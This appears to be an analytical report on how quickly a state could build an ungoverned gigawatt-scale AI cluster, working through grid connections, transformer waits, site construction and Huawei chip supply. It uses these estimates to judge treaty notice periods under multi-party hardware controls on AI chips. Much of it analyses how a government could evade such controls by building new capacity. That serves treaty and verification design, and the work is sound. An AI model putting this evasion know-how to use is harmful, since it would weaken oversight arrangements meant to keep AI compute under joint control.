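# Power and data-center construction time for a state-built AI cluster

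## What a state would have to build, and how the time is measured

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The largest draw about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly Seattle's average consumption, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. Some researchers want governments to put the chips in these data centers under multi-party control. The chips would then run large workloads only with the consent of several independent parties, so no single government could use them alone.

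A government that came to regret such an arrangement could escape it without any code-breaking, by leaving the shared chips locked and building a second set of computers. Those computers would be ungoverned compute, meaning AI computing capacity that a state can use without the consent of any other party to the arrangement. Joint control is a serious constraint if building this capacity takes five years, but it is worth much less if building takes four months.

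### The proposals, and why months matter to them

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the most detailed version. Each AI chip would carry a second processor that checks what the chip does and accepts new rules only when all participating states, or a large fraction of them, have cryptographically signed the update. Each set of rules would expire, after three months in one example, and a chip with expired rules would lock down or fall back to a restrictive baseline. They also describe a blunter tool, an operating license that would let each bloc of states switch off much of the others' AI compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a narrower variant, in which chips for a frontier training run would start only once all parties had approved the workload.

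None of this is in force. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 hardware mechanisms into four feasibility classes and put multi-party control of training runs in the lowest, "speculative". No prototype exists, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys or what should happen when a signatory fails to respond. For on-chip metering, a related mechanism, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and 4 more years before enough chips carry it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise found that most verification methods need years of research first, though they add that physical access, such as inspectors inside data centers, can often substitute for the missing technology. Build times from 2026 may therefore be out of date by the time there are any such controls for a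 state to evade.

Aarne and Petrie link the months a state spends building to the warning other states get. They write that a state able to make its own chips could leave the agreement by producing unlocked ones, "but this would give others a chance to react."

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses construction time to set how much notice a state should give before it withdraws from an agreement that caps training compute. Finke imagines a rival outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build the facilities. The signatories need enough time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but the fastest completed build of any frontier facility took about 4, so Finke recommends a notice period of 4 months.

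That number is somewhat doubtful because it depends on the assumption that the rival already has its chips, which leaves the facility as the limiting factor. The four-month record also appears to be that of Colossus 1, an xAI site below a gigawatt that reportedly took 122 days. Finke's two figures differ by a factor of three largely because they describe different things, a problem found throughout this subject.

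*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development and may cheat. The model centers on the response window, which is the time a country has to act on a secret advance by the other. A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and in Gan's example, below 6.89 months the burden of monitoring exceeds what either country gains from cooperating. The lagging country's window is set by its catch-up time, which starts at 12 months and shrinks because installed compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. It falls below the 6.89-month threshold at month 18.9 and reaches 5.74 months by the end of the second year. These numbers rest on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so they are not suitable for use in a negotiation, but the example illustrates how a difference of half a year could decide whether an agreement holds.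 Gan also assumes that the cheating state already has its computers running. If those computers were locked, the state would have to build new ones first, and the construction time would lengthen the response window.

States that respond to a violation have locked chips too. Aarne and Petrie point out that when one side has secretly prepared a way around the rules, the other may need longer to unlock its own hardware, and the cheater's lead grows in the meantime. A responding state therefore gets the full benefit of a year's warning only if it can act throughout that year.

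*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of the proposals. It found that they focus more on keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules than on stopping a state from acquiring chips outside the regime or finding capacity it has hidden.

### The parts of a site

A state that wanted to build a one-gigawatt cluster would start with a large piece of land. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres. The site should be close to power, but its distance from users hardly matters, because a language model takes far longer to write an answer than the answer takes to cross an ocean. The state would then build the shell, which is the finished building before anyone installs electrical equipment, cooling or servers.

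A data center can get electricity from on-site generation or from the public grid. On-site generation means a power plant at or beside the data center, usually with natural gas turbines, whose output never passes through the grid. A grid connection requires studies, approvals, lines and substations before it can deliver power. Many sites use both. Abilene, for example, was planned to start on its own gas turbines and add grid power later. Diesel generators provide backup when the main source fails.

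A substation sits between the high-voltage lines and the buildings, and its transformers lower the voltage to a level the site's equipment can take. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats the substation as one of three features that identify an AI data center from above, along with cooling equipment and rows of backup generators. It includes the substation because almost every site eventually gets one, even if the site opens with its own power supply.

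Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center needs a cooling system, because its chips cannot run for long without one. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 processors and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so a liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to water. Chillers (large refrigeration units) or evaporative cooling towers then release the heat outdoors.

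The state would also need the chips, which sit in servers with ordinary processors and memory, and a network of cables and switches that lets many thousands of chips work on one training run. Fit-out is the work of installing and connecting the power equipment, cooling, racks and network inside the shell.

Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and network and $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities. The most expensive part does not necessarily take the most time, and a missing transformer can delay servers that cost many times as much. The compute becomes usable only when the last input arrives, so that input is the binding limit.

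### What a gigawatt means

Two different quantities go by the name of a site's power. IT power is the capacity available to servers and networking. Facility power adds cooling, conversion losses, lighting and other overhead. Epoch AI gets from one to the other with a single multiplication:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data center's total power capacity to its IT power capacity. When it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Under those assumptions, a gigawatt of IT power needs 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts of supply.

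The difference between IT power and facility power can decide whether a site counts as gigawatt-scale. The field guide to Epoch AI's data center database gives the example of Abilene, which had 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power when two buildings were operating, a ratio of 1.4. The guide's most recent figure for the site is 824 MW of IT power. If the ratio is unchanged, facility power is about 1,150 MW, so Abilene has passed a gigawatt of facility power but is well short of a gigawatt of IT power. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

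The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak arithmetic performance. Epoch AI calculates it by adding up the peak 8-bit operations per second of all the chips at a site and dividing by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for one H100. Abilene's first two buildings came to 254,674 H100e, with about 0.81 kW of IT power per H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder conversion of 10 MW for roughly 10,000 H100e, or about 1 kW per H100e.

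These estimates were made from outside the sites. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80 percent of the time. The H100e measures only arithmetic performance, so two sites with the same H100e count can differ in memory and network speed.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Time to power is the time from a stated starting point until a site has electricity for its first running chips. The words "stated starting point" do most of the work. Suppose a government buys land in month 0, orders its first transformers in month 2, approves the project in month 6 and breaks ground in month 8. The first chips run in month 20, and the site reaches a full gigawatt in month 32. The dates are invented, but the spread they produce is realistic enough:

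| Clock starts at | Months to first running chips | Months to a full gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | 20 | 32 |
| First equipment order | 18 | 30 |
| Approval | 14 | 26 |
| Groundbreaking | 12 | 24 |

The time for a single project can be measured in eight ways, which give answers ranging from 12 to 32 months. Someone could quote the shortest to show that a state could escape a treaty quickly, or the longest to reassure a treaty partner.

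Most published build times start with the first visible work. Epoch AI, for example, uses satellite images to date the clearing of land, the completion of roofs and the end of construction. This method leaves out the owner's earlier preparation on paper, which can include finding a site, getting permits and securing a place in the queue for a turbine. A state would need longer than the published figure unless it had quietly done all this in advance.

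The end date varies just as much, because large sites open in stages. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would open its first phase in March 2026 and reach full operation in September 2027, 18 months later. Abilene's first two buildings had a quarter of the IT power that the site has since reached. So an end date means little without a stated amount of compute. A government that needs 200,000 H100e for one training run can count its build as finished long before one that needs a million.

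Other governments would measure the time from when they notice the project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that AI data centers above 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that inspectors would likely locate large ones within days or weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW (0.01 GW). Construction on this scale would probably show, perhaps as early as the clearing of the land, but a land purchase through a front company or an order for transformers that an ordinary factory could also use might not. In the invented project, a rival that first noticed the bulldozers would have 12 months before the first chips ran, although the government had been at work for 20.

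### Power or chips

Once the dates are clear, a short rule gives the compute that a state can use at any moment. Let P(t) be the IT power ready at time t, p the IT power that each H100e needs, and H(t) the number of H100e in hand. Then:

usable compute at time t = the smaller of P(t) ÷ p and H(t)

P(t) counts only power that reaches a rack with working cooling and a connected network, so a late substation, a missing chiller or an unfinished hall lowers it. H(t) counts only ungoverned chips, so a million locked H100e add nothing to it unless the state can break the locks.

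If a state had 500 MW of IT power ready and its chips needed 1 kW per H100e, it could power 500,000 H100e. With only 300,000 H100e in hand, chips would be the binding limit. The remaining 200 MW would sit idle, and another power plant would not increase the computing capacity the state could use.

If the site instead has only 200 MW of power and nothing else changes, it can run 200,000 H100e while 100,000 sit in storage. Power is now the limit, so another shipment of chips is useless until more of the site is ready.

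The value of p, the power needed per H100e, can also determine whether power or chips limit the cluster. At Abilene's 0.81 kW, the original 500 MW would support about 618,000 H100e. At 2 kW it would support 250,000, and power would become the limit with the same site and the same stock of chips. A state with less efficient chips needs a bigger site for the same compute.

The rule can also be used to find the date by which a state could run a given amount of compute. To run N H100e, the state needs N H100e of chips and N × p of IT power, so the date is when the later of the two is ready. A million H100e at 1 kW each need one gigawatt of IT power. If the site is ready in month 18 and the last chips arrive in month 30, the state can run the full million in month 30. A crash program that finished the buildings in month 10 would not change that date.

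## The case that power and buildings set the pace

Companies that build large AI data centers mostly report that they can get chips sooner than they can get a site ready to run them. Chips are standard products, so a customer with a place in the supplier's order book can have them delivered and running within months. But engineers have to design each grid connection for its particular site, and building it may require new lines across other people's land.

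Installing chips can take less time than building a data center and its power supply. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) dates the Abilene site's first delivery of Nvidia chips to June 2025. About six months later, in December, the site was running an estimated 100,000 of them on more than 200 MW of IT power. *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026) reports that a data center generally takes one to three years to build, and the grid infrastructure behind it takes five to 15.

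This view is compatible with the country having enough power plants. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that America has the electricity and that the hard part is getting it to the site. Gillett puts Abilene's peak draw at 1.2 GW, as much as 313,000 typical American family homes, and few places have power lines with that much spare capacity. In terms of the rule for usable compute, the view is that P(t) ÷ p is smaller than H(t), so the date the site is ready determines when a state can run its new cluster.

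### Carnegie's model and its timelines

The most detailed estimate of the wait comes from the same study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published in June 2026. They modeled the finances of the same imaginary 100 MW data center in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. The model covers twelve years of costs and revenue, plus the value of the business at the end, and discounts future money at about 6 percent a year.

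An American site is worth about $10 billion, and a one-year delay reduces that by about $550 million. That is more than the owner would lose from a doubling of the electricity price ($441 million), the loss of typical state tax breaks ($338 million), or a moderate tariff on servers ($172 million). The paper's conclusion is that a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual American power price to open a year sooner.

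A simple calculation roughly reproduces the $550 million. If $10 billion of value arrives one year later, at 6 percent it is worth 10 ÷ 1.06, or about $9.43 billion, a loss of $570 million. The figure is therefore mostly the cost of getting the same money later, and it doesn't measure what a government would lose from a year's delay in a race with a rival. It does support the case indirectly, because companies with hundreds of millions of dollars to gain from speed still wait about two years, so money alone does not seem to remove the wait.

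The table shows the study's estimates for five countries next to the queues for new data centers, which the study takes from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and local reporting.

| Country | Months from approval to first operation | Reported grid queue |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 | not listed |
| United States | 24 | 1–3 years; 3 in California, up to 7 in Northern Virginia |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 5–7 years |
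| South Korea | 40 | not listed |
| Germany | 42 | up to 7 years |

Most of the other countries take between two and three years. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) likewise places the United States among the world's fastest countries, but warns that a connection can take years in some parts of the country.

The months in the table run from when the developer has the main permits and a confirmed source of power to when the first chips run. They leave out the search for land, the early planning, and the climb to full capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow another year for that climb, so an American site would need 36 months from approval to reach a full 100 MW, a tenth of the cluster at issue here. Larger sites can take much longer to fill. The developers of a 720 MW data center in Northumberland, England, plan to open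 it in 2030 and finish it in 2036.

The American estimate has the best evidence behind it. It draws on 20 sites from Epoch AI's database, leaving out three that had no start date. Sites that relied mainly on on-site generation took an average of 13 months to reach their first working phase, and sites that relied mainly on the grid took 25. The estimate raises these figures to 18 and 30 months, on the grounds that queues have grown since the older projects, that Epoch AI may favor unusually fast sites, and that xAI's Colossus 1 ran gas turbines before it had formal air permits. The 24 months in the table is the average of the two raised figures.

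They also mention "an inclination to stay on the cautious side," but which assumption is cautious depends on the purpose of the estimate. A cautious investor assumes a late opening, while a treaty partner worried about another state's escape should assume an early one. The unadjusted 13 months may therefore be more useful to the treaty partner.

The paper describes its confidence in the estimates for the other countries as moderate to low. The UAE estimate of 22 months depends largely on one unfinished project, Stargate UAE. Epoch AI expects the project's first phase in January 2028, about two and a half years after the announcement. That phase is 1.4 GW, so a 100 MW site could well open sooner, but nobody has yet demonstrated this. The estimate also predates the war with Iran, which adds six months or a year in the paper's scenarios. India's 39-month estimate for grid power relies mainly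 on two projects by one company, Colt.

Every figure in the table averages a site that waits for the grid with one that starts on its own turbines or engines, so the table doesn't show the grid wait separately, which matters most to the case. If on-site power in Germany took the 18 months assumed for the United States, an average of 42 months would imply 66 months for a German site that waited for the grid. The same calculation gives 50 months for the United Kingdom. Turbines also have a waiting list, and a government that could not get them would face a delay closer to these longer estimates.

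### Why a grid connection takes years

A developer first asks a utility or grid operator for a certain number of megawatts, and the request joins a queue. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that requests from large new customers in Texas grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 474 GW by June 2026. The June total was more than five times the record peak demand, and data centers made up about 90 percent of the requests. Texas has since frozen all new permits.

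A lot of this demand will never appear. Developers often file the same project with several utilities and wait to see which can deliver first, and speculators file requests for land that has no customer. TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* cites an analysis by the research firm Wood Mackenzie that puts data center requests across the United States at 1,066 GW. Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to about 28 percent of that. After Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, began to require contracts with financial commitments, the data center load it considered highly probable fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW. Its chief financial officer, Jeanne Jones, told *The Wall Street Journal* that a typical request used to be about 50 MW and now often exceeds 1,000 MW.

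These phantom projects slow down the real ones because planners cannot easily tell them apart. But they also make the shortage look larger than it is. A government that moved its own project to the front of the queue would skip past many gigawatts of projects that nobody was going to build.

Once a request reaches the front of the queue, engineers study how the new load would affect the network. Electricity spreads across every connected path, so a new gigawatt of demand can overload a line far from the site. For the same reason, as McEntush explains, a contract with a power plant does not reserve a route from that plant to the data center. A data center built beside a power plant can still face restrictions on how it gets power. Amazon bought a campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected the plant owner's plan to send it more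 power directly, and Amazon now pays for delivery like any other customer. In Texas, regulators approved a 760 MW campus beside a gas plant only on condition that the campus can cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from the grid operator.

If the studies show that the network cannot carry the load, the utility has to reinforce it first, and new lines are slow to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a researcher who puts a typical interstate line in India at 30 to 36 months, not counting land disputes, which often add years. South Korea has delayed one major line, originally due in 2019, by eight years. The United States built an average of 700 miles of new transmission line a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year from 2012 to 2016.

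The site also needs a substation with large transformers. Manufacturers make each transformer to order, skilled workers are scarce, and the only American company that makes the right kind of steel does not make enough of it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the wait in North America at more than two years on average and up to five. Before the pandemic, it was one year. Imports supply about 80 percent of the large high-voltage units in the United States, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*, so a state under embargo could wait even longer.

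Several publications report similar waits for transformers, but most of their figures come from Wood Mackenzie. Its *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times* gives an average of about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Power Magazine cites a Wood Mackenzie survey for waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid, both in the second quarter of 2025. The E&E News estimate that waits have doubled or tripled since 2019 also comes from a Wood Mackenzie survey. pv magazine USA (2026) uses a different source, citing analysts at the consulting firm PwC for waits of up to four years. That figure is a maximum for high-capacity units, so it can't confirm the average.

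Still, a 128-week wait for transformers is about 29 months, nearly as long as the 30 months that the Carnegie study allows for a whole grid-powered project in the United States. Even if a government abolished the queue and sped up the studies, it would have no substation until the transformers arrived. Builders who finish sooner have presumably ordered early, found units in stock, or started on their own generators. The same Wood Mackenzie survey shows that smaller distribution transformers have become easier to get, so the shortage is worst for the large transformers that a gigawatt site needs most.

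Some of the most quoted waits are for power plants, which connect to the grid through a separate process from data centers. In the United States, new generation projects above 20 MW faced a median wait of 30 months for approval in 2024 and another 35 months before they began commercial operation. The Carnegie study uses these numbers to explain why data centers wait. They are relevant where the grid has no spare generation to serve a new gigawatt of demand, but a data center in a place with spare capacity does not have to wait those 65 months.

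American regulators accept at least part of the complaint. In June 2026 FERC told six regional grid operators, not including Texas's, to justify or reform their rules for connecting large customers. FERC found that the existing rules appear unjust or unreasonable because they are unclear, inconsistent or incomplete, according to National Law Review's *FERC “Show Cause Orders” Seek to Accelerate Large Load Interconnections* (2026). The orders do not themselves change any tariff, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

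### Chips waiting for power

If power comes last, some companies should have chips that they cannot use. The best-known statement of this problem came from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on a podcast in late 2025. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* reports that he was asked about the chance of a surplus of compute in the next two to three years. He replied that his biggest issue was power and the ability to finish buildings fast enough close to it. Otherwise, he said, a company could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" and nowhere to plug them in. In the longer extract in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*, he then called this "my problem today."

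The remark is genuine but often shortened. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, for example, quote the part about power but not the part about buildings. Nadella said he lacked "warm shells to plug into," meaning buildings with power and other infrastructure already in place. He did not say how many chips were idle, or how much of the delay came from the grid and how much from unfinished construction.

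Microsoft's own decisions may also have contributed. It had slowed its data center construction earlier in 2025, a period that SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* calls the "Big 'Pause'." Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) suggests that a lack of power explains the slowdown. But Microsoft may instead have been short of finished buildings in the autumn because it had built fewer in the spring. If so, the remark is evidence that buildings take a long time, and weaker evidence about the grid.

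The evidence about Amazon is more specific. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, relays a Business Insider report based on internal company emails. Amazon's cloud division expected about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion every month after that, and it was storing some of the equipment in warehouses until the power infrastructure was ready. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion in servers and network per gigawatt of IT power, $3 billion of racks needs about 115 MW. Amazon would have to bring more than one Carnegie-sized site into service every month to keep the warehouses from filling up. The emails are better evidence than a podcast because they were not written for the public, but the account does not include what share of the racks was idle or for how long.

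In a smaller case from Australia, the operator NEXTDC removed about A$140 million of contracts at one site from its investor guidance after work on the power line stalled, according to Second Order by TKN's *AI Data Centers Stack* (2026), an industry newsletter. A company has little reason to announce such a cut unless the delay is real.

The stored racks could also be evidence against this case. If Amazon could get chips within months whenever it wanted them, it would have little reason to take delivery before it had anywhere to put them. It may be keeping to delivery dates it agreed to long ago, or it may fear losing its place in the queue. Either would suggest that chips are less freely available than is assumed in this case, even for one of Nvidia's largest customers.

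Nearly all of these examples involve firms that can buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Nadella, who said that chip supply was not his problem, runs one of the richest companies in the world, and it has the American government on its side. By contrast, a state that walked out of a multi-party arrangement would have its existing chips locked, and the countries it had left might control the supply of new ones. The Carnegie paper's argument also doesn't extend to every country. Its model leaves out China, which, according to the paper, has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce.

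## The case that chips set the pace

Chinese AI companies, unlike Amazon, are likely to have electricity for a new data center before they have enough chips. The United States restricts sales to China of Nvidia's best chips, and of the memory and factory equipment that Chinese companies would need to make equally good ones. China adds hundreds of gigawatts of nameplate capacity (the maximum rated output of its power plants) in a year.

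A state that left multi-party control would probably face similar restrictions, so it could count only on chips it made itself or had already stockpiled. Most countries make no advanced AI chips. China has Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, so China is the best available test of what a well-equipped state could do alone.

### What Huawei can produce

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much wider because each Nvidia chip is far more powerful. Measured in H100 equivalents, the estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the share is only 6 percent.

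For a state that wants one large cluster, Huawei's absolute output matters more than how it compares with Nvidia's, though that comparison is a good measure of competition between the two industries. xAI's Colossus 2, the second-largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), has 1,112,000 H100e. Huawei's entire 2026 output would provide about four-fifths of that.

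The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Leading AI chips need HBM because a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows how much still depends on foreign memory:

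| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 345,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The last column is based on Epoch AI's estimate that an Ascend 950 does about half the arithmetic of an H100. The 910C makes up the rest of the 880,000 H100e. Chips with HBM made in China account for only 120,000 H100e, about a seventh of the total.

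The 950PR avoids the shortage, but it is less suitable for writing a model's answer. Huawei designed it for the stage in which the model reads a prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory bandwidth. The H100e figures don't reflect this weakness. Without the 950PRs, Huawei's 2026 output is about 505,000 H100e.

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could grow and still stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, because Nvidia's output is also growing very fast. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, should increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Huawei's annual output would then rise from roughly 120,000 H100e to about a million, while Nvidia's approached 100 million. A treaty partner watching for a breakout may care more about this eightfold increase than about how Huawei's output compares with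 Nvidia's.

These projections assume that nothing else runs short before memory does. If Huawei's supply of processor silicon or its packaging lines fall behind, output will be lower. There may be little spare capacity for making the silicon. Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2* cites a report that SMIC, Huawei's main chip manufacturer, already runs its most advanced stable production process above 93 percent of capacity.

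### How much power those chips would use

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, a region in northern China, with an estimated 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power. That is about 2.1 kW per H100e. Colossus 2 has 946 MW for its 1,112,000 H100e, or 0.85 kW each. At Horinger's ratio, the power needed for all of Huawei's 2026 output is:

880,000 H100e × 2.1 kW ≈ 1.8 GW of IT power

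With 20 to 50 percent of overhead, facility power would be between 2.2 and 2.8 GW.

Epoch AI projects that Horinger's next building will add about 37,000 H100e and 135 MW, or 3.6 kW per H100e. At that higher ratio, Huawei's 2026 output would need about 3.2 GW of IT power.

The likely reason is the change of chip. Epoch AI thinks the existing buildings hold Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, and it assumes the new one will hold 950DTs. The new building reportedly has room for 100,000 chips, and Epoch AI counts 76,000 to allow for empty racks. Dividing 135 MW by 76,000 gives 1.8 kW per chip. A 910C counts as about 0.8 H100e, so at Horinger's current ratio of power to compute it needs nearly the same amount, about 1.7 kW. But a 950DT counts as only 0.5 H100e, so the same electricity provides less measured compute.

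Huawei shrank each of the 950DT's two main pieces of silicon from about 665 to 400 square millimeters, which would explain why the chip does less arithmetic than its predecessor. Huawei probably did this because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. The 950DT also has faster memory, which the H100e doesn't count, so the 3.6 kW figure may make the chip look worse than it would be in practice.

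The 2026 output includes both kinds of chip, and about 70 percent of the units are from the 950 series. If each of the 1.5 million chips needs around 1.7 or 1.8 kW, the total is about 2.6 GW, which is between the two estimates.

These ratios are uncertain, partly because Epoch AI applies the overhead of an Nvidia server to servers that Nvidia did not make. Even if its estimate of Horinger's IT power is too high by a factor of 1.4, the ratio there would be about 1.5 kW, well above the ratio at Colossus 2, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

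| Ratio taken from | IT power per H100e | H100e in 1 GW of IT power | IT power for 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 0.85 kW | 1,180,000 | 0.85 GW |
| Horinger today | 2.1 kW | 480,000 | 2.1 GW |
| Horinger's next building | 3.6 kW | 270,000 | 3.6 GW |

A gigawatt of Huawei chips therefore provides roughly a quarter to two-fifths as much compute as a gigawatt of Nvidia chips. The gap will probably widen. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, Blackwell.

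The conversion also helps explain how American companies can be short of power while Chinese companies are short of chips. At Colossus 2's ratio, Nvidia's 2026 output would need about 20 GW of IT power. Rubin chips should reduce that somewhat, but the total would still be several times what Huawei's output needs. American companies have to find sites for most of Nvidia's chips, a much larger supply than Chinese companies have to house.

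Whether chips set the pace for a breakout depends on how a government states its goal. If it wants one gigawatt of running Huawei chips, it needs between a third and a little over half of Huawei's 2026 output. If it could claim that much, the site might be the last thing ready. If it wants a million H100e instead, Huawei's entire 2026 output would not be enough, and the cluster would need two to four gigawatts of IT power. Less efficient chips make the power problem harder too, but in a country that can build several gigawatts quickly, the chips would still arrive last.

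### Sites that are ahead of their chips

If chips set the pace, China should have large data centers without enough chips to fill them. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Z.AI, a Chinese AI developer formerly called Zhipu, had finished building a 1 GW data center that would use only Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware reported in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that the company had switched on part of it. Z.AI has little choice of supplier because an American trade blacklist has barred it from buying Nvidia chips since January 2025.

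Xataka writes that Z.AI has installed at least 10,000 chips at the site. At 1.7 kW each, 10,000 chips would use 17 MW, less than 2 percent of a gigawatt. If that were the whole installation, the building would be nearly empty, but "at least" means the total could be much higher. Tom's Hardware relays the figure as several Z.AI clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, without saying that they are all at this site.

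The report also calls for caution because it relied on one unnamed person, and Z.AI's share price jumped on the news (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*). A partly running data center may be waiting for cooling or electrical work rather than for chips. The press accounts give the size only as a gigawatt, which could mean IT power or facility power.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, plans a site of about a gigawatt at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company would install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in the region. According to Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*, the installation schedule depends largely on how many chips Huawei can make. Huawei expects to produce only a few hundred thousand 950DTs in 2026 because it lacks advanced memory and other parts, and it has other customers to supply.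 Filling the order could take more than a year.

At 1.8 kW per chip, the 160,000 chips need about 280 MW, less than a third of the planned site's power. They provide about 80,000 H100e, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. Yet they are half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If both Z.AI and DeepSeek tried to fill a gigawatt with Huawei chips, they would need most of a year's production, and possibly more than a full year's.

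But chips are not yet holding up the Ulanqab data center. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that partial operations will start in late 2027 or early 2028. Chips ordered in late 2026 would arrive at about the same time if delivery took a little over a year. The case is therefore stronger for filling a gigawatt site with Huawei chips than for running the first ones.

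DeepSeek plans to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips but still trains them on Nvidia hardware. It tried to train one model, R2, on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. A state that wanted a cluster for training might therefore need more Ascend chips than the H100e figures suggest, or more time to get its software working. Training on Ascend chips still seems possible. Xataka reports that Z.AI trained GLM-5.2 entirely on them, and Epoch AI expects in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese developers could train on domestic chips at a higher cost when they cannot get Western ones.

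For Huawei's own site at Horinger, Epoch AI uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent for the surrounding district, which means about a quarter of the district's racks are empty. A chip shortage could explain the empty racks, but so could a lack of customers.

It makes sense for Chinese companies to build data centers before they have the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400 MW data center, excluding servers, costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and about $4 billion in the United States. A company that expects a long wait for expensive chips loses relatively little by having a cheap building ready when they arrive. Empty data centers might therefore be a response to the chip shortage, and a government planning a breakout could deliberately build ahead of its chip supply too.

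Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, calls compute scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis." Chinese developers still want more high-end chips, but they have reorganized their work around the ones they have, partly by having engineers adapt models to them. That may be enough for a company that needs to keep its products competitive. Even so, Xataka reports that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, had to suspend new subscriptions in July 2026 to save compute for existing users. A government that needed a set amount of compute by a set date would have even less room to adapt.

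### Ways around the shortage

The most obvious way around a shortage of domestic chips is to import them. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 is the most powerful AI chip Washington has ever approved for sale there, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. It has more memory than an H100 but the same peak computing speed, so about 900,000 H200s would match Huawei's entire 2026 output and use much less power than Huawei's chips.

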